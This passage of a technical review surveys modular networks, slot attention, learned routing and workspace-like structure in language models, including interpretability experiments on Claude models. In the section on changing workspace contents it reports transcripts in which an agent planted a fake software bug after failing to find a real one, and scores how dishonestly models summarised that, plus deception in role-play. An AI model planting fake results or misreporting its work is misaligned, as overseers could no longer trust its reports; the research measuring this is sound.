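where each rule has its own α and β. If rule 1 is x₁ + x₂ and rule 2 is 2x₁ − x₂, the numbers 3 and 1 give 4 under the first rule and 5 under the second. Two harder versions use sequences with a separate rule at each position. In one, the rule determines which other positions to look up and how to combine what they hold. In the other, it determines how a running state changes.

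The researchers compared four networks of roughly equal size. The three modular ones have one module per rule and take a weighted sum of the modules' outputs.

| Network | What sets the weights |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | Nothing, since it has no modules |
| Modular | Each module, from the numbers and the rule label |
| Operation-only | A separate function that receives only the rule label |
| Ground-truth-routed | The researchers, who send each rule to its own module |

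All four networks receive the rule label, so perfect routing adds no information about an example and only determines how the network uses the label. With enough capacity, the monolithic network could compute anything the other three can. The comparison therefore tests whether a restriction helps training find a good solution.

### When one module covers two rules

Modules collapse when training leaves some of them idle and gives others several jobs. Mittal and colleagues show a trained network in which one module never activates and another covers two rules. With four rules, the weights might look like this:

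| | Module 1 | Module 2 | Module 3 | Module 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rule 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the rules are equally common, the modules do 25%, 25%, 0% and 50% of the work. One of the study's two measures of collapse looks at the least-used module:

collapse = 1 − R × minₘ p(m)

where p(m) is module m's share of the work. Here the result is 1 − 4 × 0 = 1, the worst possible score. Equal shares would give 1 − 4 × 0.25 = 0. The other measure takes the underuse of all the modules into account.

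In this example, a quarter of the modules' capacity is wasted, and module 4 has to learn two rules with capacity meant for one. It may still get both right because it also receives the rule label, so collapse may not lower accuracy on an easy task. But changing rule 3 later would mean retraining a module that rule 4 also depends on, which a modular design should avoid.

A network can avoid collapse without specialising. If every module contributes equally to every rule, the collapse score is zero, but no module has a job of its own. The study therefore also measures how much the choice of module reveals about the rule:

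lack of specialisation = 1 − I(module; rule) / log R

In the example, the choice of module carries 1.5 of the 2 bits needed to identify one of four rules, so the score is 0.25. The score is 1 when the modules contribute equally and 0 when routing is perfect. One further measure compares the table of weights with the nearest one-to-one assignment, and another tests whether module use follows changes in how common the rules are.

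### How much learned and perfect routing helped

The researchers trained about 20,000 networks, with 2 to 32 rules, five network sizes, and five random seeds for each set of rules. The ground-truth-routed network won most of the comparisons. The learned modular network beat the monolithic one more often than not, but usually by a small margin.

With only a few rules, the monolithic network did about as well as the modular ones and sometimes better. With many rules, perfect routing had a clear advantage, but the learned modular network gained little of that advantage because collapse and poor specialisation both got worse as rules were added. The operation-only network, whose selector receives only the rule label, did better than the fully learned one, so irrelevant information does make the selector worse. But even with only the rule label, training often failed to give each rule its own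 module.

The ranking was similar out of distribution, when the researchers doubled the variance of the inputs or changed the sequence length from 10 to between 3 and 30. However, they caution that performance on these tests often correlated strongly with ordinary performance. The study is therefore good evidence that perfect routing improves accuracy, but weak evidence that it adds robustness beyond what the higher accuracy explains.

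The study has other limits. The researchers didn't tune the networks, so a better-tuned selector might collapse less. They also trained the networks on unlimited fresh data, which probably helped the monolithic network, because built-in structure should matter most when data are scarce. The modules pool their outputs instead of exchanging messages through a narrow channel, so the study tests the selector and the division of labour but not the shared workspace.

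### Gains that come from a label or from tuning

Routing often requires information that an ordinary network doesn't receive. In *SpecDrop*, Wang and Lei (2026) measured how much that information helps. They used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, divided into 20 groups of five, and built a network with 20 parallel branches, one for each group. The network receives the true group of each image, even at test time, and gives the matching branch more weight than the others. Alignment is the share of groups that depend most on their assigned branch.

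| Network | Uses the true group | Accuracy (%) | Alignment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | No | 74.48 | – |
| 20 branches, equal weights | No | 63.08 | 3.3 |
| 20 branches, only the matching one active | Yes | 57.67 | 100 |
| 20 branches, the matching one favoured | Yes | 79.23 | 68.3 |
| Ordinary network, answers limited to the group | Yes | 85.2 | – |

Favouring the matching branch put the routed network almost five points ahead of the ordinary network. But when the ordinary network received the same label, and used it only to rule out classes from other groups, it scored six points higher than the routed network. Without that last comparison, the gain from the label would have looked like a gain from the structure. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the routed network scored 79.89% and the ordinary network with the label scored 83.7%.

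The network in the third row had perfect alignment but the lowest accuracy, probably because each narrow branch learned from only five classes. When Wang and Lei added a branch that was always active, strict routing reached 76.95%. In the synthetic study, a module that learns one rule misses little by not learning from the others. Photographs of different things share edges and textures, so strict separation does more harm. On text, where one training example can span several categories, routing did no better than equal weights. In one of these language models, the branches specialised by type of text, but overall performance didn't improve.

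Tuning can matter as much as the design. In the ImageNet tests, a competing model with a learned router scored 63.06% when it had experts in every block. A tuned version with the experts placed differently scored 76.69%, better than the ordinary network. A researcher who tested only one version could have concluded that learned routing helps or that it is harmful, depending on which version they chose.

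### Segmentation models as a rival to slots

The case against slots is that other methods now separate objects better. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) compared slot networks with segmentation models, which outline the objects in an image and usually learn from outlines drawn by people. On Movi-E, a set of synthetic scenes with 11 to 23 objects each, the best slot network's masks scored 29.9 for overlap with the true objects. HQES, a segmentation model trained on about 151,000 images, scored 63.8 without any training on those scenes. The comparison isn't equal, since slot networks learn to find objects without outlines, but a designer who only needs good masks has little reason to avoid using outlines.

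The researchers then tested whether separating objects makes a classifier more robust to misleading backgrounds. Their method cuts out each object and places it on grey, then chooses one cut-out to classify with CLIP, a widely used network pretrained on images and captions. One version chooses the cut-out that a group of five CLIP models classifies with the most certainty. The other uses the true answer and chooses the cut-out that makes that answer most probable. The table gives accuracy in percent, measured for Waterbirds on the worst-performing group of images.

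| What CLIP classifies | Waterbirds | ImageNet-9 | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 83.6 | 91.9 | 17.6 |
| Slot cut-out, chosen by certainty | 83.8 | 84.0 | 52.4 |
| Segmentation cut-out, chosen by certainty | 86.8 | 88.6 | 60.4 |
| Slot cut-out, chosen with the true answer | 92.1 | 93.8 | 57.7 |
| Segmentation cut-out, chosen with the true answer | 96.0 | 95.2 | 68.0 |

Segmentation beat slots in every matched comparison. The last two rows overstate what a deployed system could do, because using the true answer to choose a cut-out gives the classifier several chances to be right. Rubinstein and colleagues include these rows to measure the quality of the cut-outs, and do not recommend the method for use. When the choice didn't depend on the true answer, the cut-outs raised accuracy greatly on ImageNet-D and slightly on Waterbirds, but lowered it on ImageNet-9.

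Separating objects improved robustness when the system selected the right object, so these results count only against using slots to separate them. The difficulty is selecting the right object, and a shared workspace has the same problem when its selector selects which information to admit.

The cut-outs also exposed a problem with CounterAnimals, a popular robustness test that compares photographs of animals in usual and unusual surroundings, such as polar bears on snow and on dirt. CLIP's accuracy was 15 points lower in the unusual surroundings. With the backgrounds removed, the gap was still 8.5 points, so more than half of it probably arises because the photographs taken in unusual surroundings are harder for other reasons. An architecture that ignored backgrounds perfectly would therefore still seem to fail the test.

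### Pretrained features as a rival to slots

Large pretrained networks may make slots unnecessary even where nobody supplies outlines. In *Exploring the Effectiveness of Object-Centric Representations in Visual Question Answering*, Karimi Mamaghan, Papa and colleagues (2024) trained 684 transformers to answer questions about images, using 15 kinds of image representation. Without fine-tuning, pretrained networks such as DINOv2 did about as well as the best slot networks or better.

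Differences in size and training data make this comparison hard to interpret. The study's DINOv2 has 304 million parameters and was trained on 142 million images, while the original slot attention network has 0.9 million parameters and was trained only on the dataset under test. The fairest comparison is with DINOSAURv2, which adds slots on top of DINOv2. When a two-layer transformer answered the questions, DINOSAURv2 did better than plain DINOv2 on three datasets. With five layers, plain DINOv2 did almost as well. The information was therefore already in the pretrained features, and slots made it easier for a small network to use.

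Another result from the study goes against the sceptics. The researchers gave a single-vector autoencoder eight times as many images as a slot network, five times as many training steps, and a 20-layer transformer instead of a two-layer one. It still did worse, so the extra data and computation couldn't make up for the single-vector format. But DINOv2's region vectors also beat the autoencoder despite having less data, less training and a smaller transformer, so the result favours using several vectors per image, whether or not each stands for an object.

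The most recent evidence is less favorable to slots. *Lost in the Slots* (Dey, Sahdev and colleagues, 2026) compared slot networks with the pretrained networks they are built on by connecting each to several language models. The pretrained features did better in almost every comparison. With Vicuna-7B as the language model, the pretrained network DINOv2 scored 86.8% on POPE, a test of recognizing whether an object is in a picture, and the slot network FT-DINOSAUR scored 82.3%. On a test of finding the object that a phrase describes, DINOv2 scored 67.4% and FT-DINOSAUR scored 45.1%.

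Singh and colleagues had found a similar ranking, but their slot networks used only seven vectors per image, which could have caused the losses. Dey and colleagues raised the number to 144, and the POPE score reached only 83.2%. They also added a control that earlier studies lacked, replacing each slot with the average of DINOv2's vectors for the image regions it covered. This changes only the learned contents of the slots and keeps the number of vectors and the division of the image. With seven FT-DINOSAUR slots, a simple classifier identified the object's category 49.1% of the time from the slots and 61.2% from the averages. For DINOSAURv2, the two were almost equal, at 62.8%. In these tests, the learned contents of a slot were at best about as useful as a plain average of pretrained features.

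The same control shows that dividing the image well does matter. FT-DINOSAUR outlines objects more accurately than DINOSAURv2. When both used averaged features, the better outlines raised accuracy on CV-Bench, which includes questions about spatial relations, from 56.2% to 58.5%. The gain is small and reported without a spread, but accuracy rose on all three question-answering benchmarks.

### How much data and scale explain

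The sceptics' broadest claim is that robustness comes mainly from the training data. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) tested this on new combinations of familiar properties in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* They trained an ordinary network with no slots or modules, and varied the number of training images separately from the number of combinations they showed.

More images of the same combinations barely helped. With three values per property and three of the nine combinations in training, four times as many images still left accuracy 60 to 80 points lower on new combinations than on familiar ones. Training on a larger share of the combinations helped a great deal. When training included fewer than 10% of them, the network did no better than chance on the rest. Accuracy on the rest was about 60% to 80% when training included 25% to 75% of the combinations, and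 it exceeded 90% on most datasets when training included more than 75%.

After the network had learned from many combinations, its vector for an object became close to the sum of one vector for the colour and one for the shape. Suppose red is (1, 0), blue is (3, 0), cube is (0, 2) and sphere is (0, 5). A blue sphere is then (3, 5), a red cube (1, 2) and a red sphere (1, 5). Adding the blue sphere and the red cube and subtracting the red sphere gives (3, 2), the vector for a blue cube. Uselis and colleagues prove that if the vectors add up exactly, and the colour and shape vectors are sufficiently independent, two combinations for each colour and each shape are enough to classify all the others correctly.

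An ordinary network can therefore learn a composable format from its data, without any built-in structure, but it needs a lot of data. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, 75% of the combinations is 7,500, and even LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, lacks many plausible pairs. The researchers chose the best version of each network using the test data, so the accuracy figures are biased upward. Pretrained networks did better than networks trained from scratch, but they also improved with more combinations. This fits Kapl and colleagues' finding that slots are most useful when data are limited.

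*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 6,000 versions of language models saved during training. It plotted each version's loss on general text against its loss on tasks such as commonsense questions. Models trained on the same data fell on nearly the same curve, even when one was a transformer and the other was Mamba, which processes text through a running state instead of attention. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially, but changing model size had little or no effect. Larger models did better on both general text and the tasks, but at the same loss on general text, they did about as well on the tasks as smaller models.

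This is strong evidence that common differences between architectures matter little for generalization. It is weaker evidence about bottlenecks, because none of the models had a narrow workspace, slots or discrete messages. The same method would work well for testing such designs. A network that is more robust only because it is more accurate would lie on the same curve as existing models, while one whose structure adds robustness should lie on a different curve. Few of the workspace and slot studies separate these two cases.

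### The defenders' reply

Defenders can point to the sceptics' own main experiment. The network with ground-truth routing did clearly better than the one with learned routing, though both had the same kind of modules, so the structure is useful when the modules divide the work correctly. On this reading, the problem is training, and the selector needs a better training method.

The cause of collapse is well enough understood to make this plausible. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, describe how it feeds on itself. A module that responds slightly more strongly receives more examples, learns more from them, and then responds more strongly still. Their remedy adds two terms to the loss:

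routing loss = (average entropy of each input's routing) − (entropy of the modules' overall use)

Entropy measures how evenly the weights are spread. With four modules, sending every input to the same one gives 0 − 0 = 0. Spreading every input evenly over all four gives 1.39 − 1.39 = 0. Sending each input to a single module, while using all four equally across inputs, gives 0 − 1.39 = −1.39, the lowest possible value. The loss therefore discourages both collapse onto one module and an even blend of all four, and it needs no labels for the modules.

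In small image classifiers, the method produced modules that responded to recognisable categories such as dogs or vehicles. Classes from the same broad category went to the same module about three times as often as expected by chance. On 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the ordinary network's, although only one module was active in each modular layer. So modules can learn to specialise without anyone specifying what each should specialise in. But the modules did not make the network more accurate, and the main comparisons did not test distribution shift. Defenders still need to show that learned specialisation brings the benefits that perfect routing brought in the synthetic study.

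Sceptics can also question what perfect routing proves, because the researchers wrote the rules and built a network with exactly one module for each. Photographs and text may not divide into separate rules, or may divide in several ways that suit different tasks.

### An experiment that would separate the two readings

The sequence version of the synthetic task offers a good starting point, since each position has its own rule. The experimenters could leave certain orders of rules out of training and test on those, a harder shift than Mittal and colleagues used and one that they suggest for future work. They would then train five networks with the same data, size, inputs and tuning budget:

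1. A monolithic network.
2. A modular network with an ordinary learned selector.
3. The same network with the added terms against collapse.
4. A modular network with the correct routing fixed in advance.
5. A modular network with a wrong routing fixed in advance, for example by position in the sequence instead of by rule.

The wrong fixed routing is a useful control because a fixed selector may make training easier even when its routing is wrong. It is as stable and balanced as the correct routing, so if both do equally well, the advantage comes from easier optimization rather than the division of labour.

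The experimenters would match the networks for accuracy on familiar orders of rules, then compare them on the new orders. If training is at fault, the terms against collapse should bring the network with the learned selector close to the one with correct routing in both specialisation and accuracy on the new orders, and both should beat the monolithic network. If the sceptics are right, the modular networks should do no better than the monolithic one in this comparison, or their modules should specialise without making them more robust.

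A version with photographs would also need to give every network the same pretrained features and give an ordinary network any label that the routing uses. Wang and Lei controlled for the label, which was enough to reverse the ranking, but they tested only on ordinary images.

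## The view that language models form a workspace without being built to

Uselis and colleagues found that an ordinary network can learn to combine colours and shapes from its data, without slots or modules. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) make a similar claim about workspaces in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They argue that a small part of the internal activity of Claude models does much of what a workspace does in global workspace theory. The model can report the contents of this activity, and many later computations can use them.

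These models were not designed with a shared memory or separate modules. If training produces a workspace anyway, adding one by hand may be unnecessary. That depends on whether the learned structure also limits what passes between parts of the network, since most arguments for a designed workspace rely on that limit.

### How the lens works

A transformer keeps a vector for each position in the text, and every layer reads it and adds to it. After the last layer, the network multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix, W_U, to get a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know which tokens a vector in a middle layer makes the model more likely to output, either immediately or later. They calculated how a small change to the vector h at layer ℓ and position t affects the final vectors at that position and later ones:

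J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over positions t, positions t′ ≥ t, and 1,000 texts

This matrix is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Multiplying a middle-layer vector by J_ℓ, normalising the result and applying W_U gives a ranked list of tokens. J_ℓ is averaged over texts because a single text would mix a vector's general tendency to produce a word with its use in that text. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the list in the middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

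The lens also gives each token a direction in the space of vectors. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a sum of enough token directions could describe almost any vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the privileged part, the J-space, as the positively weighted sums of a few token directions, usually at most 25. The same numbers also hold everything else the network represents, so the J-space is not a separate memory.

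The researchers use the token directions to edit the network's state as well as read it. Suppose a vector contains 3 units of the "spider" direction and 0.5 units of the "ant" direction. A swap changes these to 0.5 and 3, without changing the part of the vector at right angles to both directions.

### What the swaps changed

Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step factual questions, swapping the unspoken middle step produced the answer that matched the new step in 70% of trials with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

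Swapping the middle step, "spider", took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, "8". This suggests that the network first finds the animal and then uses it to find the number. If the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer, the two swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Another objection is that any direction that encodes the concept might work equally well. To test this, the researchers built a vector for each middle step without the lens, by averaging the network's activity over prompts that implied that step. They then split each vector into a J-space part, which typically explained 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. The table gives results for 90 two-step questions.

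| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| Token directions from the lens | 60% |
| J-space part of the independent vector | 61% |
| The rest of that vector | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space part held at its original values | 6% |

The drop from 28% to 6% suggests that the rest of the vector works mainly by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space. This is good evidence that the J-space carries the middle step. The token swaps still failed in 40% of trials, so either the lens misses part of the representation or the network has other ways to reach the answer.

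A workspace should also make the same content available to many processes. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the model's internal direction for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed to match. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the answer that matched the swap came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, whose directions were only weakly active before the swap. The evidence for a common format is therefore strong for some kinds of content and weak for others.

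### Tasks that run without the J-space

In global workspace theory, routine processing doesn't need the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space made the model name French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But the model still continued the Spanish passage in fluent Spanish and still detected a French sentence inserted into it.

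A test with 11 passages of fixed line width gave a similar result. When the model continued a passage, it broke lines in about the right place, although the J-space contained almost no numbers. When the model was asked how many characters a line had, the number appeared in the J-space, and swapping it for another changed the answer. The model can therefore use line length for routine behaviour without representing it in the J-space, and bring it into the J-space when a question requires it.

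Another experiment removed the ten most active token directions at every position, over a range of layers. It kept the directions for words the model was about to output, so that the test would target reasoning rather than output. The heaviest removal reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero. Scores for sentiment classification, multiple-choice knowledge questions and finding answers in a passage barely changed. Scores for translation, summaries, analogies and open-ended trivia fell well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Accuracy on maths problems fell less when the model wrote out its steps, probably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

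It is hard to predict whether a new task will need the J-space. Multiple-choice and open-ended trivia questions both test knowledge, but only the open-ended ones needed it. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that "automatic" could mean "able to run without the J-space", but then the claim that automatic tasks don't need it would be true by definition. The language and line-width tests avoid this problem because the routine task was easy to identify in advance. Most practical tasks aren't easy to classify in advance, so a designer can't assume that a deployed system's important decisions pass through the J-space.

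### Small, but not a bottleneck

The J-space seems to work as a workspace only in the middle layers, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. Around 25 token directions are typically active there at once, and together they explain at most 10% of the variance in activity.

The number of separate ideas is smaller. When the model read a list of 80 unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were present in the J-space at any point, and only one or two in any one layer. When all the words were animals, nearly the whole list appeared after the model had read the first few, including animals it hadn't read yet. The J-space was probably representing the category, with many animal words as its parts. When the list changed from animals to colours, the colours displaced the animals within a few words.

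The J-space has a small capacity, but information can bypass it, so it isn't a bottleneck in the sense used here. Modules in a designed workspace can exchange information only through that workspace. In a transformer, every layer can also read the 90% or more of activity outside the J-space, and attention can carry that activity to later positions. The Spanish and line-width tests show that some of this information affects the output without entering the J-space, and a disturbance could presumably do the same.

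izaktait, in *Working Memory or Global Workspace*, objects to the name for a related reason. On this reading, the layers do the processing, and the J-space only keeps information stable between them, which makes it a working memory. For reliability, the choice of name matters less than the fact that information can go around the J-space. Goyal and colleagues expected limited capacity to make modules specialise, and that argument needs modules that cannot avoid the limit. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found separate modules at all.

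There is better evidence that many parts of the network read the J-space. In the middle layers, the next processing block amplified token directions about ten times as much as random directions. Some of this amplification is expected, because the lens selects directions by their effect on later layers.

More convincing evidence comes from a test of attention heads, the units that carry information between positions. The researchers switched off the 1% of middle-layer heads that seemed most specialised in carrying J-space content. The model then reported concepts inserted into its activity 9% of the time, down from 54%, while switching off the same number of random heads did not lower the rate. In ordinary text, the model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, against 2% with the random heads off. These heads therefore matter for reporting J-space contents but have little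 effect on most text prediction.

### Tests on other models

An independent replication fitted the lens to five small models (124 million to 1.7 billion parameters) and repeated the swap test on the two-step questions each model answered correctly. "Concentration" measures how much of the network's activity lies along the lens's main directions, where 1 is the level expected by chance.

| Model | Swaps that changed the answer to match | Concentration |
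|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million | 0 of 7 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 0 of 15 | 1.05 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 3 of 8 | 1.97 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 11 of 28 | 2.14 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion, base | 18 of 37 | 2.00 |

The difference between 0 successes in 22 attempts and 32 in 73 is too large to plausibly be due to chance. In GPT-2, the middle step was readable in 13 of the 22 cases, but swapping it never produced the matching answer. A network therefore may not use a concept even when that concept is readable in it.

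The base model showed the effect after being trained only to predict text, so the effect doesn't require the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The base model succeeded more often than the assistant version (49% against 39%), but the difference could be due to chance. The replication doesn't show what produced the effect, because GPT-2 and Qwen3 differ in data, architecture and vocabulary. The models also answered different questions correctly, so the test wasn't the same for each.

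The link to verbal report did not replicate. Each small model had to think of an item from each of 14 categories and name it. At most one of each model's items was readable in its middle layers before the model named it. Workspace-like reasoning may therefore appear in smaller models than workspace-like reporting does, though there are too few cases to establish that order.

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extended the lens to nine models that process both images and text, from the Qwen3-VL, DeepSeek-VL2 and Gemma 3 families. They tested whether a question controls which part of an image becomes readable. For each of 100 photographs, they chose three objects and wrote a question about each one without naming it. An image counted as a success only if, in the same layer, each question made its own object's name rank above the other two.

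This is a strict test, because a network that ranked the objects in the same order for every question would score zero. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the score stayed near zero in the early layers and rose sharply in the layers that Huang and Wang identify as the workspace. The score rose much less when a grey image replaced the photograph, so the names didn't come from the wording of the questions alone. Selection also improved in the corresponding layers of the other models, although the models' layers were organised differently.

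Huang and Wang also tested whether the networks needed the selected content. A model saw a national flag and had to name the country's capital. To test whether the part of the model's state that represented the country was necessary, they replaced it with the corresponding part from a run with a grey image and checked whether the answer became wrong. To test whether it was sufficient, they put the country part from the flag run into the grey-image run and checked whether this restored the right answer.

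With 35 token directions for each country, the country part was sufficient in about 85% of cases in Qwen3-VL-8B, but both necessary and sufficient in only 15%. In all three families, necessity fell as the models got larger. Larger models may have more alternative routes to the same answer, which would make the J-space even less of a bottleneck in them. Or the chosen directions may miss more of the information a larger model holds about the country. In a related test, replacing the network's whole state changed every answer, so the missing information was somewhere in the state. That result fits both explanations.

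To examine how this selection develops, Huang and Wang connected a trained image network to a trained language model and trained only the connection. Objects became readable early in training, but the question didn't reliably determine which object was selected until later. Because the language model didn't change, the experiment shows how new inputs come under an existing network's control, not how a workspace first forms.

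### How far the comparison with the brain goes

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) assess the findings against the brain theory they helped develop. They exchanged drafts and ideas with one of the Anthropic researchers, and some of their suggestions led to experiments, so their commentary is not an independent test of the findings.

They accept the comparison on most functional points. The contents of the J-space are reportable, limited and widely available, and the model uses them for flexible reasoning but not for routine processing. They also accept that training produced this division without anyone designing it.

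One of their suggestions led to a test that resembles the Stroop task from the 1998 simulation, in which a workspace had to override a habitual response. The model read a description of France that didn't name it, and then had to name either France or a different country. With the "France" direction removed from the early workspace layers, the model could still name France, but it failed about five times as often when it had to name a different country. These layers therefore seem to help suppress an obvious answer.

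Dehaene and Naccache were less sure about ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of content into the brain's workspace. Gurnee and colleagues later tested for it by feeding the network blends of two country names. In early layers, the network's state followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly at a threshold. This supports the comparison with the brain's workspace. The lens can't have created the effect, because the main measurement didn't use it.

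Capacity was another concern, since 25 active concepts is far more than the usual estimate of three or four items for human working memory. The word-list results narrowed the gap by showing that many tokens can belong to one idea. Asking the model to hold a concept in mind made it moderately worse at arithmetic, which suggests the two tasks compete, though perhaps less than they would in a person.

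Two differences remain. The theory predicts that the brain has dedicated workspace neurons, while the J-space shares its units with all other content. The brain also sustains its workspace through loops, while a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token. Dehaene and Naccache consider the first difference largely irrelevant to function. The second may matter less than it seems, because successive layers can perform some of a loop's functions, and the model can read the text it has already written.

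### Changing the contents instead of the architecture

If a trained model already has a workspace, an engineer may be able to change what enters it instead of building a new one. Gurnee and colleagues tried this with Haiku 4.5. They interrupted 10,000 partly finished tasks to ask the model to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on the reflections. They did not ask it to reflect in the later tests.

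In one test, the model summarised 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted a fake one. On a scale from 0 (an open admission) to 1 (presenting the fake as real), the average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 in the original model to 0.07 in the trained model. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25. Most of the improvement therefore depended on the new contents of the J-space.

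In a second test, with 100 role-play scenarios, training lowered a deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing a similar set of directions raised it to 0.23. But removing those directions also raised the original model's score, to 0.48, so part of this effect did not depend on the new training. Both tests suggest that training can change behaviour through the J-space, but they don't establish that the change would persist on unfamiliar kinds of tasks.

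### Workspaces added on purpose

Jahshan, Ben Ishay and Yavits (2026), however, argue in *MANAR* that standard attention has neither the functional bottleneck nor the means of global integration that workspace theory describes. They replace it with a layer that includes a central workspace, built around a trainable memory of abstract concepts. The J-space results count more against their claim about integration than their claim about a bottleneck, because they show widely shared content in standard transformers but no channel that all information must use.

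A different approach adds a bottleneck to a model that has already been trained. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) proposes periodically rewriting the key-value cache, where a transformer stores the keys and values of earlier tokens. The cache suits a bottleneck because attention can reach earlier text only through it. *Why the Brain Consolidates* (2026) describes a version in which a second network, the refiner, revises the cache in several steps while the language model, Llama-3-8B, stays fixed. The refiner is meant to minimise a form of mutual information, which is similar to the purpose of the penalty on bits in the variational information bottleneck.

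In the early layers, the refiner mostly moved the cached entries together, with more than 80% of the update shared. In the deep layers, the shared part fell below 50%, and the refiner edited entries more selectively.

The study measures generalisation as the gap between training and test perplexity (how poorly a model predicts a text) on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A smaller gap can mean the model memorises less, but it can also come from worse predictions on the training problems. Because the test problems resemble the training ones, the gap does not measure robustness under distribution shift.

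A study would need a matched control with the same extra training to show that either kind of addition improves on what an ordinary pretrained model already does.

### What a link to reliability would require

The main experiments on the J-space show what information a network uses, but they don't measure robustness or calibration. A network can consistently use the wrong information, and it can be overconfident even when it uses the right information.

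Dehaene and Naccache ask whether the J-space encodes the model's confidence, its errors and the limits of its knowledge. The closest evidence comes from a test in which the model had to copy a sentence without thinking about a named concept. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in the J-space in 93% of these trials and "damn" in 82%, and neither appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. These words could reflect error detection or a response to the instruction itself. The test can't distinguish the two because the forbidden concept also appeared in nearly every trial, leaving almost no successes for comparison.

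A better test would use questions that the model sometimes gets wrong. Researchers could record how strongly the middle step appears in the J-space and use AUROC to measure how well that score separates right answers from wrong ones. The score would need a higher AUROC than the model's output probability on the same questions. To test calibration, they would convert both measures into probabilities using one set of questions, then compare their ECE on new questions, including some from an unfamiliar source.

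If the J-space in the experiment with blended country names settles on one country whether the evidence is balanced or clear, its contents may look equally certain in both cases. When the evidence is evenly balanced, an answer given with confidence close to 1 would be right only about half the time. The early layers still reflect the proportions of the blend, so they might give a better measure of uncertainty. Comparing confidence scores from before and after the J-space settles on one country would test this.

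To test robustness, researchers could remove the active token directions and compare how much accuracy drops on familiar and shifted versions of the same task, removing random directions as a control. A larger drop on the shifted version would suggest that the J-space helps the model handle the shift. Removing part of a trained network can also disrupt it in ways unrelated to the shift, so a stronger study would train several models that are equally accurate on familiar data but rely on the J-space to different degrees. GPT-2 and Qwen3 differ in that reliance, but they differ in too many other ways to serve as matched controls.

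## Does a shared workspace make a model consistent across modalities?

The J-space appeared in models that nobody had designed to have a workspace. A research group in Toulouse instead builds a workspace to connect separately trained networks. The group wants the same content to produce the same internal vector whether it arrives as a picture, a sentence or a list of measurements. A model that reads only this vector should then respond the same way to all three.

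VanRullen and Kanai (2020), in *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory*, proposed the design, which they call a global latent workspace. It starts from networks that each handle one kind of data and have a latent space, an internal layer whose vectors summarise the input. The workspace is an additional space that exchanges vectors with all of these latent spaces. VanRullen and Kanai expected it to be at least about as large as one latent space but much smaller than all of them combined, so that the networks would have to compete for it. They predicted that every connected network would become more robust to out-of-distribution inputs, including inputs altered on purpose to cause mistakes.

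Devillers, Maytié and VanRullen (2023), in *Semi-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning through a Global Workspace*, built a global workspace for vision and language. In their main dataset, Simple Shapes, each picture shows one coloured shape on a black background and is paired with either a list of attributes, such as position, size and colour, or an English sentence. Frozen networks compress each picture and each sentence to 12 numbers. They trained only an encoder from each modality into the workspace and a decoder back out. Only one modality is encoded into the workspace at a time, so there is no competition and no selector. The workspace also has 12 numbers, so it is no narrower than the picture's vector.

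### The four losses

Let x be a picture's vector and y the vector of its description. The encoders are e_v for vision and e_t for text, and the decoders are d_v and d_t. Training combines four losses:

translation: ½ ( ‖d_t(e_v(x)) − y‖² + ‖d_v(e_t(y)) − x‖² )

contrastive: − Σᵢ log cᵢᵢ − Σ_{i≠j} log(1 − cᵢⱼ)

demi-cycle: ½ ( ‖d_v(e_v(x)) − x‖² + ‖d_t(e_t(y)) − y‖² )

full cycle: ½ ( ‖d_v(e_t(d_t(e_v(x)))) − x‖² + ‖d_t(e_v(d_v(e_t(y)))) − y‖² )

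In the contrastive loss, cᵢⱼ is the cosine of the angle between the workspace vectors of picture i and description j. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so the loss aligns the vectors of matching pairs and separates the rest. The translation and contrastive losses need matched pairs, while the two cycle losses work on unmatched pictures and descriptions.

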